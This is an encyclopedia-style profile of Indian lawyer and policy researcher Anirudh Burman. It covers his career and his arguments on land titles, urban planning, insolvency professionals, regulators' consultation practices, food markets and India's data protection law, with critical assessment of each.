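# Anirudh Burman: Career and Views on Regulation in India

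## Training, posts and present role

Anirudh Burman is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who studies regulators, land markets and cities. He works at XKDR Forum, a policy think tank in Mumbai, but is best known for his earlier years at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He has also written on bankruptcy, data protection and, briefly, artificial intelligence, and much of that work examines whether the Indian state can carry out its laws.

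Burman moved to XKDR Forum recently, and older profiles still give his previous job. WRI India's *Anirudh Burman* page lists him as its Program Head for Policy Research, Knowledge and Engagement. But The 1991 Project's *Reform in Practice* (2026), an interview of 23 July, and Burman's *Using Land for Economic Development* (2026), an essay of 13 August, both give his affiliation as XKDR Forum. The economist Ajay Shah co-founded the forum, according to Pune International Centre's *Prof. Ajay Shah* page. Shah had earlier worked at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), where he and Burman wrote a paper together.

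### Education and early work

Burman earned his first law degree, a B.A. LL.B. (Hons), at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata. By 2010 he was at PRS Legislative Research, a New Delhi organisation that prepares briefings on bills before Parliament. He wrote posts for PRS about the bills and court rulings of 2010 and 2011, including bills to cap liability for nuclear accidents and to prevent torture, and draft rules under the Right to Information Act. He then completed a master's in law at Harvard Law School in 2012.

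Burman's other early employers included Amarchand Mangaldas, a corporate law firm where he worked in Mumbai, and the Centre for Policy Research, a New Delhi think tank that does research and training in public policy. Both jobs are listed on Carnegie India's *Anirudh Burman* page and Sai University's *Anirudh Burman* page, but neither page dates them, so it is unclear whether they came before or after PRS. The year of his first degree is not public either.

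In his early work at PRS, Burman summarised, step by step, how the Judicial Standards and Accountability Bill would handle complaints against senior judges. The government introduced the bill in December 2010. A complaint would go to a National Judicial Oversight Committee, which would pass it to a scrutiny panel of a former chief justice and two sitting judges. If the panel saw grounds for a case, the committee would appoint investigators with some of the powers of a civil court. A judge found at fault might get a warning or lose judicial work. In serious cases the committee would ask the judge to resign. If the judge refused, it would advise the president to begin removal, which had to go through Parliament. In *Legislative Brief*, Burman and Prasad (2011) analysed the bill at greater length for legislators. Burman also summarised a parliamentary committee's report on foreign investment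 in retail.

After Harvard, Burman turned his attention to Parliament. Prompted by corruption allegations against senior officials, he wrote *Legal Framework for the Parliamentary Oversight of the Executive in India* (2013), in which he argued that Parliament was the right body to monitor the central government because ministers already answer to it directly. He expected more oversight work to also benefit policy, since members would gain expertise they could apply to it.

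### NIPFP, Carnegie India and WRI India

Burman worked as a legal consultant at NIPFP, an autonomous research institute in New Delhi under India's Ministry of Finance. His work there covered land titles, land records and financial regulation, and he helped draft the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016. The date he joined is not public. His page on RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists work on insolvency and regulators from 2015 and 2016 and an NIPFP working paper on food markets from 2018.

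Burman had moved to Carnegie India by 16 January 2019, when it published the earliest article of his there that is easy to find. He joined its Political Economy programme, which studies economic and regulatory policy. Carnegie India's podcast *Data Protection in India with Anirudh Burman*, made shortly before a data protection bill reached Parliament in December 2019, introduces him as an associate fellow. He later became associate research director and fellow, and still held that post when he recorded Ideas of India's *Anirudh Burman on Rethinking India’s Land Regulation* on 15 July 2024. While an associate fellow, he was also on the visiting law faculty of Sai University, a private university in Chennai, but it is unclear for how long.

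Burman next joined WRI India, the Indian arm of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. WRI India works on climate, energy, food and land use in more than twenty Indian states. He had joined by 6 June 2025, when the daily Business Standard published an article of his on cities, so he must have left Carnegie India in the eleven months before that. He left WRI India between June 2025 and July 2026. Business Standard's *Anirudh Burman* page still gave his WRI title in February 2026, but that may only be an old byline.

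Burman has sat on Indian government task forces on urban development and on data governance. WRI India does not name the task forces or give their dates, so it is unclear how much influence he had on them.

### State capacity and independent regulators

**State capacity**, a term that recurs in his work, is a government's ability to carry out what its laws and policies require, given its staff, skills, money and procedures. For example, India's state governments maintain land records, but Burman (2020) noted in a paper on title insurance that these records are in poor condition in many parts of the country. Passing another law about land records does not by itself provide surveyors for villages.

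An **independent regulator** is a public body created by statute outside the ministries to make rules for a sector, supervise firms and impose penalties. One example is the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which oversees the stock markets. Roy, Shah and colleagues (2018) recount in *Building State capacity for regulation in India* that India's economic reforms were meant to move the oversight of markets from government departments to such specialised bodies.

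Together, the two ideas raise the worry that a legislature can quickly copy a foreign regulator's powers but not its staff. In the 2019 podcast, Burman said that India has "fairly low regulatory capacity" compared with the rich countries whose data protection laws it was borrowing from. He cited international indexes without naming them, so the remark is better read as his starting point than as evidence for it. By then he had tried to measure one part of the problem in a paper with Bhargavi Zaveri on how two Indian regulators make their rules.

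### Uncertain titles

Burman has worked on land both at NIPFP and in his present job. In India, a name in the land register is only evidence of ownership, which a rival claimant can rebut in court. A careful buyer has to trace a plot back through earlier sales and inheritances, and may still lose it. A bank that takes the plot as security runs the same risk. As a result, city land that ought to be sold, or to hold a larger building, often sits idle or in litigation.

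Burman pressed the government on land reform around the 2019 general election. Burman (2019), in *Land Reform a Game-Changer that Narendra Modi Government has Overlooked*, complained that politicians of every party were competing over farm loan waivers while ignoring land use reform. After the election, Burman (2019), in *India Has to Attack Causes of Land Litigation*, linked the prime minister's hopes of making business easier to the causes of frequent land litigation.

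The usual remedy is conclusive titling, in which the state guarantees that the registered owner is the true one. This is the long-term aim of the central government's programme to modernise land records. An October 2019 article on land titling in The Indian Express argued for it on the model of the Torrens system. Under that system, the register must match the facts on the ground, a buyer need check only the current entry and not past dealings, and the state insures owners against its own mistakes.

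In *Making Land Titles in India Marketable* (2019), Burman proposed private title insurance as an alternative. An insurer examines a property's history and, for a premium, agrees to bear the loss if the title later fails. In effect, this would have the market provide the third Torrens principle without waiting for the first two. The real estate act of 2016 already allowed state governments to require such insurance for building projects, but nobody was selling it in India at the time, according to Pune International Centre's *Reforming Land markets*, a policy paper from January 2019. The paper also called for better government records, and suggested that part of the central funding for land records should depend on each state's score on an index of its property records and services.

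A year later Burman asked how the government should regulate these insurers. All the foreign jurisdictions he compared required such insurers to hold reserves against insolvency, though the exact rules varied. He recommended light regulation for India, arguing that the industry barely existed and that a regulator would lack the information to supervise some parts of it well. This applies his argument about capacity, that a regulator should have less to do where it knows little.

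A large advantage of the insurance proposal is that the state would not have to resurvey the country first. But an insurer must search the same bad records as everyone else, and will probably charge most, or refuse cover, where titles are worst. Insurance also compensates an owner who loses in court without correcting the register. Supporters of conclusive titling could fairly argue that a private market would serve new apartment blocks in large cities and do little for villages. Only experience with actual policies would show whether they are right.

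### Building rules, planning and the cost of land

Clear titles would not settle what owners may do with their land. In *The Changing Imperatives of India's Land Markets*, Burman (2022) observed that the liberalisation of 1991, which freed much of Indian industry from state control, did little for land. Formally, the state still decides how, where and for what purpose people may use it. Burman thought this role suited India less and less as cities grew and rural workers left farming.

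In cities, the control works through building rules. The best known is the floor space index, the ratio of a building's total floor area to the area of its plot. With an index of 1.5, the owner of a 1,000-square-metre plot may build 1,500 square metres of floor, whether on two storeys or ten. Other rules require space between the building and the edges of the plot, and zoning restricts how the building can be used. If the index is low, a growing city has to spread outwards or fit more people into its existing floor space. In the July 2026 interview, Burman called for much looser limits and pointed to Maharashtra, which has raised its index and simplified some of its zoning across the state.

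Burman wants fewer restrictions on individual plots but more public planning of the network around them. When more people live on the same plot, they produce more rubbish and sewage and use more water, and Indian cities already cope badly with flooding. Roads and drains therefore have to be planned before the towers are built. Burman told The 1991 Project that for fifty or sixty years Indian cities had the wrong kind of planning, in the form of master plans full of prohibitions, and that they now let buildings rise with too little planning of any kind. The June 2025 article in Business Standard makes a similar argument, that cities are complex, decentralised systems and a government cannot transform them by prescribing outcomes.

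The August 2026 essay discusses who pays for the roads and drains. Indian governments usually assemble land for development by compulsory acquisition, under a 2013 law that raised compensation and made resettling displaced people central to the process. Burman accepts that this protects owners, but he thinks it is a poor way to finance a city. The state spends heavily on land years before the project earns anything, and sometimes has too little left to build the infrastructure. Lawsuits and delays raise the cost further. The family that sold receives a single payment and no share in the land's later development, while tenants and informal occupants may lose their homes or incomes.

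Burman would keep compulsory acquisition for works such as metro lines and trunk sewers, where one owner who refuses to sell can block a whole network. For other projects, he prefers arrangements that leave owners with a stake. Under land pooling, owners hand their plots to an authority, which redraws the boundaries, sets aside land for streets and parks, and returns smaller plots with services attached. A hypothetical household that gives up 1,000 square metres might get back 600 worth more than the original holding. Gujarat has long used a version of this in its town-planning schemes. Long leases are another option, though Burman concedes that they are not automatically cheaper and that the state should compare the discounted value of the rent with the purchase price.

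Part of the money for infrastructure would come from value capture, in which the state recovers some of the rise in land prices that its own investment has caused. For instance, it might sell the right to build extra floor space or levy a charge on owners near a new metro station. Burman treats a rise in land values as the owner's private property, and he would let the state claim only a limited share of the part that public action created. He would do the accounting within a local area plan, which lists the new building rights alongside the cost of the services they will require.

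The money must also reach the institution that provides the services. In Delhi and several other cities, a development authority plans land and grants the rights, while a municipality or utility has to supply water and collect waste. Burman would either put both jobs in one body or make the authority share its revenue by a fixed rule. For public parks, he suggests limited commercial concessions in which the operator pays for upkeep and the city guarantees access.

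Burman acknowledges that none of these instruments is new, but claims that they work better together. He argues this from principle, without estimating what an Indian city would save. The essay also gives no method for separating the part of a price rise that a metro line caused from the part that would have happened anyway. The lack of a method matters because owners will dispute the figure, and an authority that cannot defend its valuations will be back in court.

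The capacity problem is sharpest in Burman's proposal for the urban fringe. Much of India's new building happens in places that still have village councils, so he would give those councils the power to plan layouts, reserve land for roads and collect development charges before houses are built. The timing makes sense, since laying a drain through a finished neighbourhood costs far more than laying one through a field. But he does not say where a village council would find the planners and valuers to do this work.

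## Research on regulators, insolvency professionals and food markets

Between 2015 and 2019 Burman worked mostly on how regulators are set up and run. He thought a regulator's quality depends on its design and procedures as well as its powers. A body with ample powers can still regulate badly if it protects its own members or if outsiders cannot see how it makes decisions. He applied this view in two papers, first to a profession that India was about to create and then to existing regulators. Both appeared in the working paper series of the Indira Gandhi Institute of Development Research (IGIDR) in Mumbai, although Burman was at NIPFP.

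### A new profession for bankruptcies

Under India's bankruptcy code of 2016, when a firm cannot pay its debts, a licensed **insolvency professional** runs it and manages the resolution process while the creditors decide whether to rescue or close it. Burman and Roy (2015), in *Building an institution of insolvency practitioners in India*, asked how the state should create and regulate this profession.

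In *Building the institution of Insolvency Practitioners in India* (2015), a summary of the research, Burman argued for regulating insolvency professionals because clients cannot easily judge their work. He compared the profession with medicine and law, where people often learn much later that they received bad advice. In a bankruptcy, the clients are the failing firm and its creditors. If the law forces them to hire a professional whose work they cannot judge, a bad one can collect a fee for doing very little. Insolvency professionals also act partly as agents of the state, so their misconduct damages trust in the whole process.

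India usually regulates a profession by giving one national body of its members the power to set and enforce standards. Burman thought this had failed with the Bar Council for lawyers and the Medical Council for doctors. He wrote that they rarely disciplined anyone and didn't regularly test their members' skills. He blamed their design, which gave them more reason to protect members than clients. The summary gives no disciplinary figures, so this part of the argument rests largely on the two councils' reputation.

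Burman did not want the government to regulate the profession directly either. A sophisticated profession develops its own norms as clients' needs change, and he expected state intervention to slow this down.

He and Roy therefore proposed a two-tier system in which a government regulator would recognise and supervise several competing self-regulatory organisations, each with its own members. The state would make consumer protection a key objective and define offences and penalties. The organisations could differ in their entry requirements, codes of conduct and complaint handling, as they do in the United Kingdom. Burman wanted each to work like a small state rather than a club, with clearly defined powers to write standards, investigate complaints and impose penalties.

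Competition is the weakest part of the design. Burman expected members of an organisation with a poor reputation to lose business. But professionals choose which organisation to join, so an organisation could also grow by being lenient. Reputation prevents this only if creditors can tell the organisations apart. A large bank that sees many bankruptcies might be able to, but a small supplier owed money by one failed firm probably could not. Burman saw a related danger in for-profit organisations, and wanted the state to regulate their ownership and governance.

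The government's December 2015 bill allowed several organisations under one regulator. Burman welcomed it but found a serious gap, since it set no minimum rules for how the organisations should govern themselves. In particular, it did not make the people who judged complaints independent or separate them from those who wrote the standards.

He returned to the subject in two Business Standard columns written with Rajeswari Sengupta, an economist at IGIDR. On 9 October 2016 they warned that poor regulation of the profession would lead to poor bankruptcy outcomes. On 20 November they cited the United Kingdom and Canada as countries with well-developed, self-regulated professions.

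### The system India built

India adopted something close to the two-tier proposal. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *IBBI Regulations on Insolvency Professionals, 2016* describes the resulting system as "regulated self-regulation". The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Board of India (IBBI) is the principal regulator, and several insolvency professional agencies supervise their members day to day. Anyone who wants to practise must enrol with an agency and register with the board.

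Besides supervising the agencies, the board writes the rules that professionals must follow in bankruptcies, as Insolvency Law Academy points out, and disciplines individuals itself. DAKSH, a research organisation, lists several early cases. In 2018 one professional quoted a fee of 137.5 million rupees without justification and was suspended for a year. Another lost his registration for helping to pass off a one-time settlement as a plan to rescue the firm.

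These cases are encouraging because Burman had complained that the lawyers' and doctors' councils seldom punished anyone. But a few examples do not show how common discipline is, or whether the agencies, on which his design relied, judge their own members fairly.

Most insolvency professionals are chartered accountants, and most are men in metropolitan cities, according to an article hosted by IBBI. The article describes the eligibility rules as robust and reports that insolvency professionals have enough work, though women earn less than men.

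Burman's part in the 2016 code is hard to establish. According to his Carnegie India biography, he helped draft it. In 2015 he wrote only that the paper with Roy was part of the research that "fed into" the reforms. The finance ministry had set up a committee on bankruptcy law in late 2014, and its report of November 2015 included a draft law. Sengupta and Sharma say they both belonged to the committee's research secretariat. It is unclear whether Burman did too or worked on the text at another stage. It is safest to describe him as one of several researchers who contributed to the code.

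### Measuring how regulators make rules

Because regulators are not elected, Burman and Bhargavi Zaveri, a researcher at IGIDR, wanted to measure how well these agencies listen to the people their rules affect. Their 2016 paper, *Regulatory responsiveness in India*, covered the telecom and securities regulators. The published version, *Measuring Regulatory Responsiveness in India* (2019), added the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, and the authority that sets airport charges.

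Political scientists use "responsiveness" broadly to mean how far a government reacts to people's needs and demands. Burman and Zaveri narrowed it to how a regulator consults the public when it makes rules. They defined it through a list of good practices from international guidelines and earlier research, and turned the list into eighteen benchmarks.

Eight of the benchmarks concerned a regulator's internal capacity, such as whether it had a manual for running consultations. These were the benchmarks closest to Burman's interest in state capacity, but he and Zaveri dropped all eight because the regulators published too little information to score them.

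The remaining ten tests were worth one point each, with part of a point for some practices that a regulator followed only sometimes. A regulator earned points if it:

- published a paper or draft explaining the proposed rule
- contacted the groups most likely to be affected
- published the comments it received
- allowed time for people to answer each other's comments
- replied to the comments
- offered more than one way to comment
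- announced when it would decide
- named the official in charge
- cited its legal power to make the rule
- allowed at least 30 days for comments.

Burman and Zaveri applied these tests to the rules that the four regulators issued from January 2014 to April 2016. They counted circulars and orders as well as formal regulations, as long as these bound a whole class of firms or the public.

| Regulator | Rules issued | Rules preceded by consultation | Average days for comments | Score out of 10 |
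|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 48 | 27 (56%) | 27 | 4.57 |
| Airports | 70 | 29 (41%) | 18 | 2.41 |
| Securities | 175 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 1.1 |
| Reserve Bank | 1,064 | 14 (1%) | 30 | 0.02 |

The published paper gives the Reserve Bank a total of 0.2, but the individual scores add up to about 0.02. None of the four regulators replied to comments, named the official in charge or announced when it would decide. Parliament was also a weak check, because regulators had to present only formal regulations to it, which made up 29% of the securities regulator's rules and about 4% of the Reserve Bank's.

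Some of the scoring is crude. A regulator earned the point for adequate time only if every consultation lasted at least 30 days. The Reserve Bank, with a median of 30.5 days, therefore scored zero, the same as the airport regulator, with a median of 14. The count also gives equal weight to a circular that consolidates old rules and one that changes a market. This may make the Reserve Bank look worse than it was, though 14 consultations in 28 months is still very few.

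Burman and Zaveri concluded that regulators consult more when their founding laws require it. The laws for telecoms and airports required transparency, while those for the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator did not. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially as both low scorers regulate finance. The telecom regulator also scored almost twice as high as the airport regulator, even though the telecom law requires only transparency and the airport law spells out duties to consult and explain decisions.

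Burman and Zaveri presented the results to a wider audience in *How Responsive Are India's Regulators?*, which BloombergQuint published on 19 April 2019. They argued that surprise rules make it hard for firms to plan, and gave as an example the Reserve Bank's sudden order that banks stop serving people who dealt in virtual currencies. They also wrote that the telecom regulator publishes its own responses to comments, which contradicts the paper, where it scored zero on this test. They may have confused the regulator's responses with the public's counter-comments, which it did publish.

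The scoring's biggest omission is whether consultation changes the rule, so a regulator could score ten out of ten while ignoring every comment. Burman and Zaveri mention in a footnote that the securities regulator at least twice issued final regulations identical to its discussion paper. *Participatory governance in regulation making* (Zaveri, 2016) describes a similar problem. The same regulator issued five discussion papers in December 2015 and decided on three of them on 11 January, but had not published the responses by 17 January. A better test would compare each draft with the final rule and trace the changes back to comments.

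### How Indian regulators are judged now

Indian regulators have adopted more formal procedures since then. *Regulating the regulators* (Aggarwal and Sane, 2026) examined six financial regulators, all of which now have a written framework for making rules. Five require consultation, usually for at least 21 days. The Reserve Bank and the securities regulator now respond to comments, which neither did at the time of the earlier study, but they still do not publish the comments.

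Aggarwal and Sane randomly selected one 2025 consultation document from each regulator. None of the regulators included a cost-benefit analysis or considered an alternative to regulation in its document, and each broke at least one of its own rules. Only the insurance regulator cited the legal provision that allowed it to act. The sample is small, but failures this uniform are unlikely to be due to chance.

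The results support only part of Burman and Zaveri's conclusion. Regulators with more demanding frameworks explained more clearly what problem they wanted to solve. But the insolvency and pension regulators left out the economic analysis that their own binding regulations required. It seems a written duty can get a regulator to publish a document without making it do the difficult analysis.

Jaitly and Shah (2026) are harsher in *Regulation in India*, a draft paper for a conference in August. They argue that many regulators now control the products and processes of private firms much as ministries once did. Shah is Burman's colleague and former co-author, so he is not a detached judge of Burman's work.

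Jaitly and Shah would judge a regulator by its founding law and organisation, the rules and orders it produces, and the health of the industry it oversees. They treat a regulator's losses in appeal tribunals as a sign of poor legal reasoning. They also want regulators to support every new rule with evidence of a market failure and a comparison of possible remedies, and then to consult the public, citing Burman and Zaveri on consultation. They suspect that intrusive regulators contributed to weak private investment after 2011, but the timing alone cannot show this, and they accept that there were other causes.

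They propose rewriting the founding laws, because officials respond to the incentives those laws create. Roy and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018, expecting capacity to develop gradually once the law required good procedures. The 2025 documents suggest that somebody must also enforce the procedures. Jaitly and Shah would give much of that job to boards with a majority of independent directors, though they acknowledge that many existing boards provide little real scrutiny.

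### A national market for food

Burman's last NIPFP working paper was about food markets, where he thought regulation was much of the problem. In *Diagnosing and overcoming sustained food price volatility*, Burman, Patnaik and colleagues (2018) counted 14 cycles of rising and falling food inflation in the 34 years from 1983. They suspected a "cobweb" cycle, in which farmers plant according to last year's price. After a high price they plant too much, the next harvest pushes the price down, and they then plant too little. For example, the price of tur dal, a staple pulse, soared in 2015. Farmers planted more of it, and the price fell steeply after September 2016.

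The paper listed futures markets, storage, foreign trade and freer trade within India as remedies, and concentrated on the last. Most states had laws giving local market committees special powers over the sale of crops. In Andhra Pradesh, nobody could buy a listed crop in a committee's area without registering as a trader. Karnataka required new private markets to keep a minimum distance from existing ones. Checks at state borders made it still harder to move food to where it was scarce. As evidence that markets were fragmented, the paper cited persistent differences between them in the price of masoor dal, a common lentil, from 2011 to 2014.

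They proposed a national law that would let farmers and traders buy and sell across state lines, overriding state restrictions. The committees' markets would remain but face competition from others. A permanent commission would look for taxes, checks and paperwork that obstructed trade, and advise central ministers and the states on what to change. They argued that the constitution already gave Parliament the power to do all this, because it protects free trade within India and lets Parliament legislate on trade in food. They left open whether the new market would need a regulator.

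The proposal addresses local shortages better than it addresses the cobweb cycle. If the harvest fails in one state, traders can bring in food from another. But if farmers across the country plant more after the same high price, every state will have a surplus at once. The paper offers the cobweb only as a conjecture and does not test it against planting data.

In 2020 the central government introduced a law that let farmers sell outside the state-regulated markets, much as the paper had recommended, though it is unclear whether the paper influenced the law. Parliament repealed it in 2021 after more than a year of farmers' protests. The paper had examined in detail whether Parliament could override the states, but not whether farmers would accept such a law.

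## The case for a narrower data protection law

In 2019 Burman began publishing on personal data, which the Indian government planned to put under a regulator with powers over the whole economy. The plan grew out of a Supreme Court case about Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Opponents argued that Aadhaar violated their privacy, but an old ruling held that the constitution contained no right to privacy. The five judges hearing the case sent that question to a bench of nine. In August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the nine held that privacy is part of the fundamental right to life and that it extends to personal information. They did not say how the state should protect it.

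A month earlier the government had asked a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to draft a data protection law. In its July 2018 report, the committee reasoned that people who hand over data seldom know what happens to it, which leaves the recipient free to abuse it. It called any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data a **data fiduciary**, after the legal term for someone who must act in another's interest. Under its proposal, such an organisation could use the data only for purposes the person would reasonably expect.

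The committee built its law on consent. It admitted that "on the internet today, consent does not work", because people accept long forms that they do not read, would not understand and cannot negotiate. But it thought the idea was sound and that companies were obtaining consent badly. It wanted clear and specific requests, a right to withdraw consent, and a regulator that could punish abuse.

The government's Personal Data Protection Bill, introduced in December 2019, kept this structure. It would let people see, correct and transfer their data, and fines could reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide turnover. A new Data Protection Authority would write detailed rules, supervise firms and impose penalties.

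### Consent, cost and capacity

Burman agreed that India would benefit from a law but thought this one was too broad. Before the bill appeared, he criticised the committee in *Will a GDPR-Style Data Protection Law Work For India?* (Burman, 2019) for not estimating what its proposals would cost. The committee had borrowed heavily from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, yet the European Commission assessed the GDPR's economic effects in 2012. Much of the benefit it expected came from replacing different national rules with a single set. Burman pointed out that India's existing privacy rules already applied across the country, so India could not gain in this way. This is one of his better arguments because it does not depend on a foreign estimate applying to India.

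In a longer critique, *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?*, Burman (2020) traced the bill's breadth to the Puttaswamy judgment. Indian courts had earlier used privacy to protect people from particular intrusions, such as police visits at night or telephone tapping. The nine judges in Puttaswamy made privacy a right worth protecting for its own sake. Burman thought this had led the drafters to regulate nearly every use of data without first asking which uses hurt people.

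He then argued that stronger consent rules would not protect anyone. In a 2011 study, a large software company's users spent a median of six seconds on its licence agreement, and at most 8 percent read it in full. Other researchers tracked 48,000 visitors to ninety online software companies and found that about two shoppers in a thousand opened the agreement. Burman expected longer notices to tire people further, and thought people might even become careless because they trusted the law to protect them.

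Both studies are foreign and concern software licences, which people may treat differently from a request for their medical records. Burman faulted the committee for collecting no evidence on how Indians value their privacy, but he had none either. The committee had already conceded that people don't read notices, so these figures do little to settle whether better notices would help.

Burman expected the bill's costs to hurt small firms most. Only 4,000 of India's estimated 63.39 million enterprises were large, and big banks and telecom companies already followed their own regulators' data rules. The bill exempted a small firm from some duties only if it processed data by hand, so a shop with a computerised customer list might not qualify. To show the scale of such costs, he cited a UK Ministry of Justice estimate that the GDPR would cost Britain a net £220 million in the first year and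 £2.1 billion over fourteen years.

The ministry's assessment dates from 2012, when the GDPR was still a proposal, and Burman himself had warned in 2019 that foreign figures might not hold for India. The count of 63 million enterprises is also a weak measure of the burden, because it does not show how many of them kept digital records.

The Data Protection Authority would have had to regulate hotels, car dealers and lenders without knowing any of these businesses well. It would also have had to decide when a dataset was anonymous, while people kept finding new ways to identify the individuals in it. Burman predicted that an overstretched authority would either issue many rules without checking their results or use its large fines to look effective. Its board would have no independent members, and the government would decide how it consulted the public. He and Zaveri had found that public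 consultation was weak at other regulators.

His main evidence on capacity was an international comparison of regulatory quality, in which India did much worse than France, Germany and the United Kingdom. This supports caution, but a country's average cannot show how a new body with its own staff and budget would perform.

Burman's last objection was that the bill let the central government exempt any of its agencies from any or all of the law and choose the safeguards that would apply to them instead. Until then, official surveillance had to follow procedures under the Telegraph Act of 1885 or the Information Technology Act of 2000. He feared that the exemption would become a separate source of surveillance power. In a newspaper column that December, *The Draft Personal Data Protection Bill is Flawed*, Burman (2019) had already warned that the fight for privacy might end with less privacy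 and less innovation.

### Banning harmful terms

Under Burman's alternative, organisations would still need consent to collect personal data. The law would uphold a contract that a person had willingly agreed to, unless it contained a term that a regulator had listed as too harmful. He took the idea from consumer protection, citing an EU directive on unfair contract terms. Firms would no longer have a general duty to limit the purposes of processing or to delete data afterwards. They would instead be held responsible for specific injuries, such as fraud, identity manipulation and discrimination on grounds that the constitution prohibits.

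Suppose a lending app's terms allow it to message a borrower's contacts about a missed payment. Under the 2019 bill, the authority would ask whether the borrower had specifically agreed to this and whether it fell within the stated purpose. Under Burman's scheme, the authority would ask whether the term was on the banned list or the messages had caused a recognised injury. If neither was true, the borrower would probably have no remedy.

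The scheme would give a regulator much less to do, but the regulator would have to learn which terms cause harm before it could list them, and companies could reword banned terms. The scheme also relies on consent at least as much as the committee's did. People who spend six seconds on an agreement have not knowingly accepted the terms that remain legal, so Burman's evidence is hard to reconcile with his view that consenting adults should take responsibility for their choices.

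Burman opposed purpose limits partly because of machine learning. A company that trains a model on a large dataset often cannot predict what patterns the model will find, so it cannot list every use when it collects the data. He cited an example from Norway's data protection authority in which a bank's algorithm uses a person's Facebook activity to decide whether she gets a mortgage. He thought such methods could bring credit to people whom Indian lenders overlook. That is a benefit in a country where many people cannot get a loan, but the same algorithm could reject an applicant for something she wrote to friends. His list of injuries would cover this only in some cases, such as when the model discriminated by caste or gender.

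### Storing data in India

The 2019 bill also required organisations to keep certain kinds of data in India, a policy known as data localisation. In 2021 Burman and Upasana Sharma examined whether localisation would achieve the government's four aims. They found that it would not prevent foreign surveillance or help enforce data protection law, because storing data in India does not by itself give the government a legal claim to it. For the other two aims, faster police access and economic growth, they scored nine possible designs against weighted criteria.

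Indian police often need data that a company collected in India but stores abroad. Requests through legal assistance treaties take ten months on average, so Burman and Sharma gave speed half the weight when they scored the policy options. Light restrictions combined with agreements between governments scored highest, since foreign companies must obey their home country's laws even if the data is in India. Free flow of data under the existing treaties scored lowest.

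A rule that companies store data in India but may process it anywhere scored highest for growth. The weights explain much of this result. Burman and Sharma gave a combined 74 percent of the weight to demand for local services and advantages for Indian firms, and had no separate criterion for the higher prices that Indian users might pay. In 2019 Burman had cited an estimate that economy-wide localisation could cost India up to 0.8 percent of its GDP. The two findings may be compatible, because the rule scored in 2021 was milder, but he and Sharma measured a policy's appeal to producers more than its effect on growth.

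### From the 2019 bill to the 2023 Act

A parliamentary committee spent two years on the 2019 bill and wanted to extend it beyond personal data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Burman (2022), in *The Withdrawal of the Proposed Data Protection Law Is a Pragmatic Move*, welcomed the decision as a chance to reconsider whether India needed a powerful regulator with too little capacity. Others were alarmed, and the Internet Freedom Foundation wrote to the minister about the consequences for people's digital rights (*Concerned about the withdrawal of the Data Protection Bill, 2021*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Are we there yet?* points out that Indians now had a constitutional right to privacy but no meaningful statute to support it.

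The government's next draft, in November 2022, replaced the authority with a Data Protection Board that could investigate breaches and impose penalties but could not make regulations. In *Resisting the Leviathan*, Burman (2022) praised this change above all. He expected businesses to try different ways of complying and the Board to develop standards case by case. He regretted that the draft kept the state's exemptions, and stressed that the Board's independence from the government would matter.

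Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. In *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, published that October, Burman (2023) called it "modest and pragmatic". The Act created no criminal offences, gave people no right to move their data between companies, and had no general requirement to keep data in India. He thought it would cost businesses much less than the 2019 bill, though he did not estimate the saving. He objected mainly to the discretion the Act gave the central government.

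| Provision | What the government may do | Burman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7(b) | Use personal data without fresh consent to provide a benefit or licence, if the person earlier agreed to receive another one | Agencies could combine their databases |
| Section 17(2)(a) | Exempt any agency from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order | A separate clause already frees criminal investigations from notice and consent |
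| Section 17(5) | Exempt any business from any provision, if it does so within the first five years | There are no criteria, and an exemption can last indefinitely |

Burman also thought the Data Protection Board was badly designed. The government appoints its members and sets their terms of service. The Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but only one member has to be a legal expert, and the chairperson may assign a case to someone who isn't. Burman also worried that members might not be impartial if the chairperson chose who conducted each inquiry.

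### A strong regulator or a strong ministry

Burman objected to broad powers with few limits in both 2020 and 2023. In 2020 he opposed a strong regulator, but he also attacked the government's exemptions. He did not ask Parliament to abolish the authority, but wanted a smaller one with some independent members and a detailed duty to consult. His complaint in 2023 that the government had kept the power is consistent with that position.

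Burman was less consistent about what should replace the authority. In 2022 he welcomed its removal and said India might need such a regulator once its digital economy matured. A year later he called it "problematic" that important rule-making powers lay with the central government. The ministry had little more experience of data protection than a new authority would have had, and it was less independent. He suggested that government departments had built up some skill by regulating telecoms and insurance before independent bodies took over, though he conceded they had not always regulated well. The small independent regulator he described in 2020 would have met both objections, but he did not press for it when the new draft came out.

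His view of consent changed more, and he did not explain why. The DPDP Act still relies on notices, consent and purpose limits, much of which he had wanted to drop. In his 2023 paper, he barely mentions that people don't read notices, and he calls the 2019 bill's general preventive framework "welcome", although it had been his main target in 2020. Perhaps he had come to accept such rules as long as they were cheap to follow.

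Critics who cared more about rights shared some of his premises. Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed in *India's new data bill is a mixed bag for privacy* (2022) that nobody reads the terms. But he added that consent is not free when people must give up data to get basic services. This is a strong reply to Burman's wish to hold people to the terms they accept. Sherman was most concerned about the state's exemptions. He wrote that the Indian government had used dubious claims about public order to suppress protest and shut down the internet.

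Faraz Siddiqui's *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* (2026) rejects the assumption that creating a regulator by law makes it independent, and treats the DPDP Act as the exception. Burman had relied on the government to adopt good appointment practices and leave the Board alone. Siddiqui's more basic objection is that a Board that needs the government's restraint is not independent of it.

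### The law in late 2026

The Act is taking effect in stages under rules the government issued in 2025. Bhumi Sharma writes in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* that the main operational rules do not fully apply until 13 May 2027. It is therefore too early to test Burman's expectation of lower compliance costs.

One stage began on 13 November 2026, when companies could start applying to become consent managers (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026). These are intermediaries through which people can give consent to businesses. Applicants need a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, and the Board is supposed to assess them (Prokerala, *Personal data protection*, 2026).

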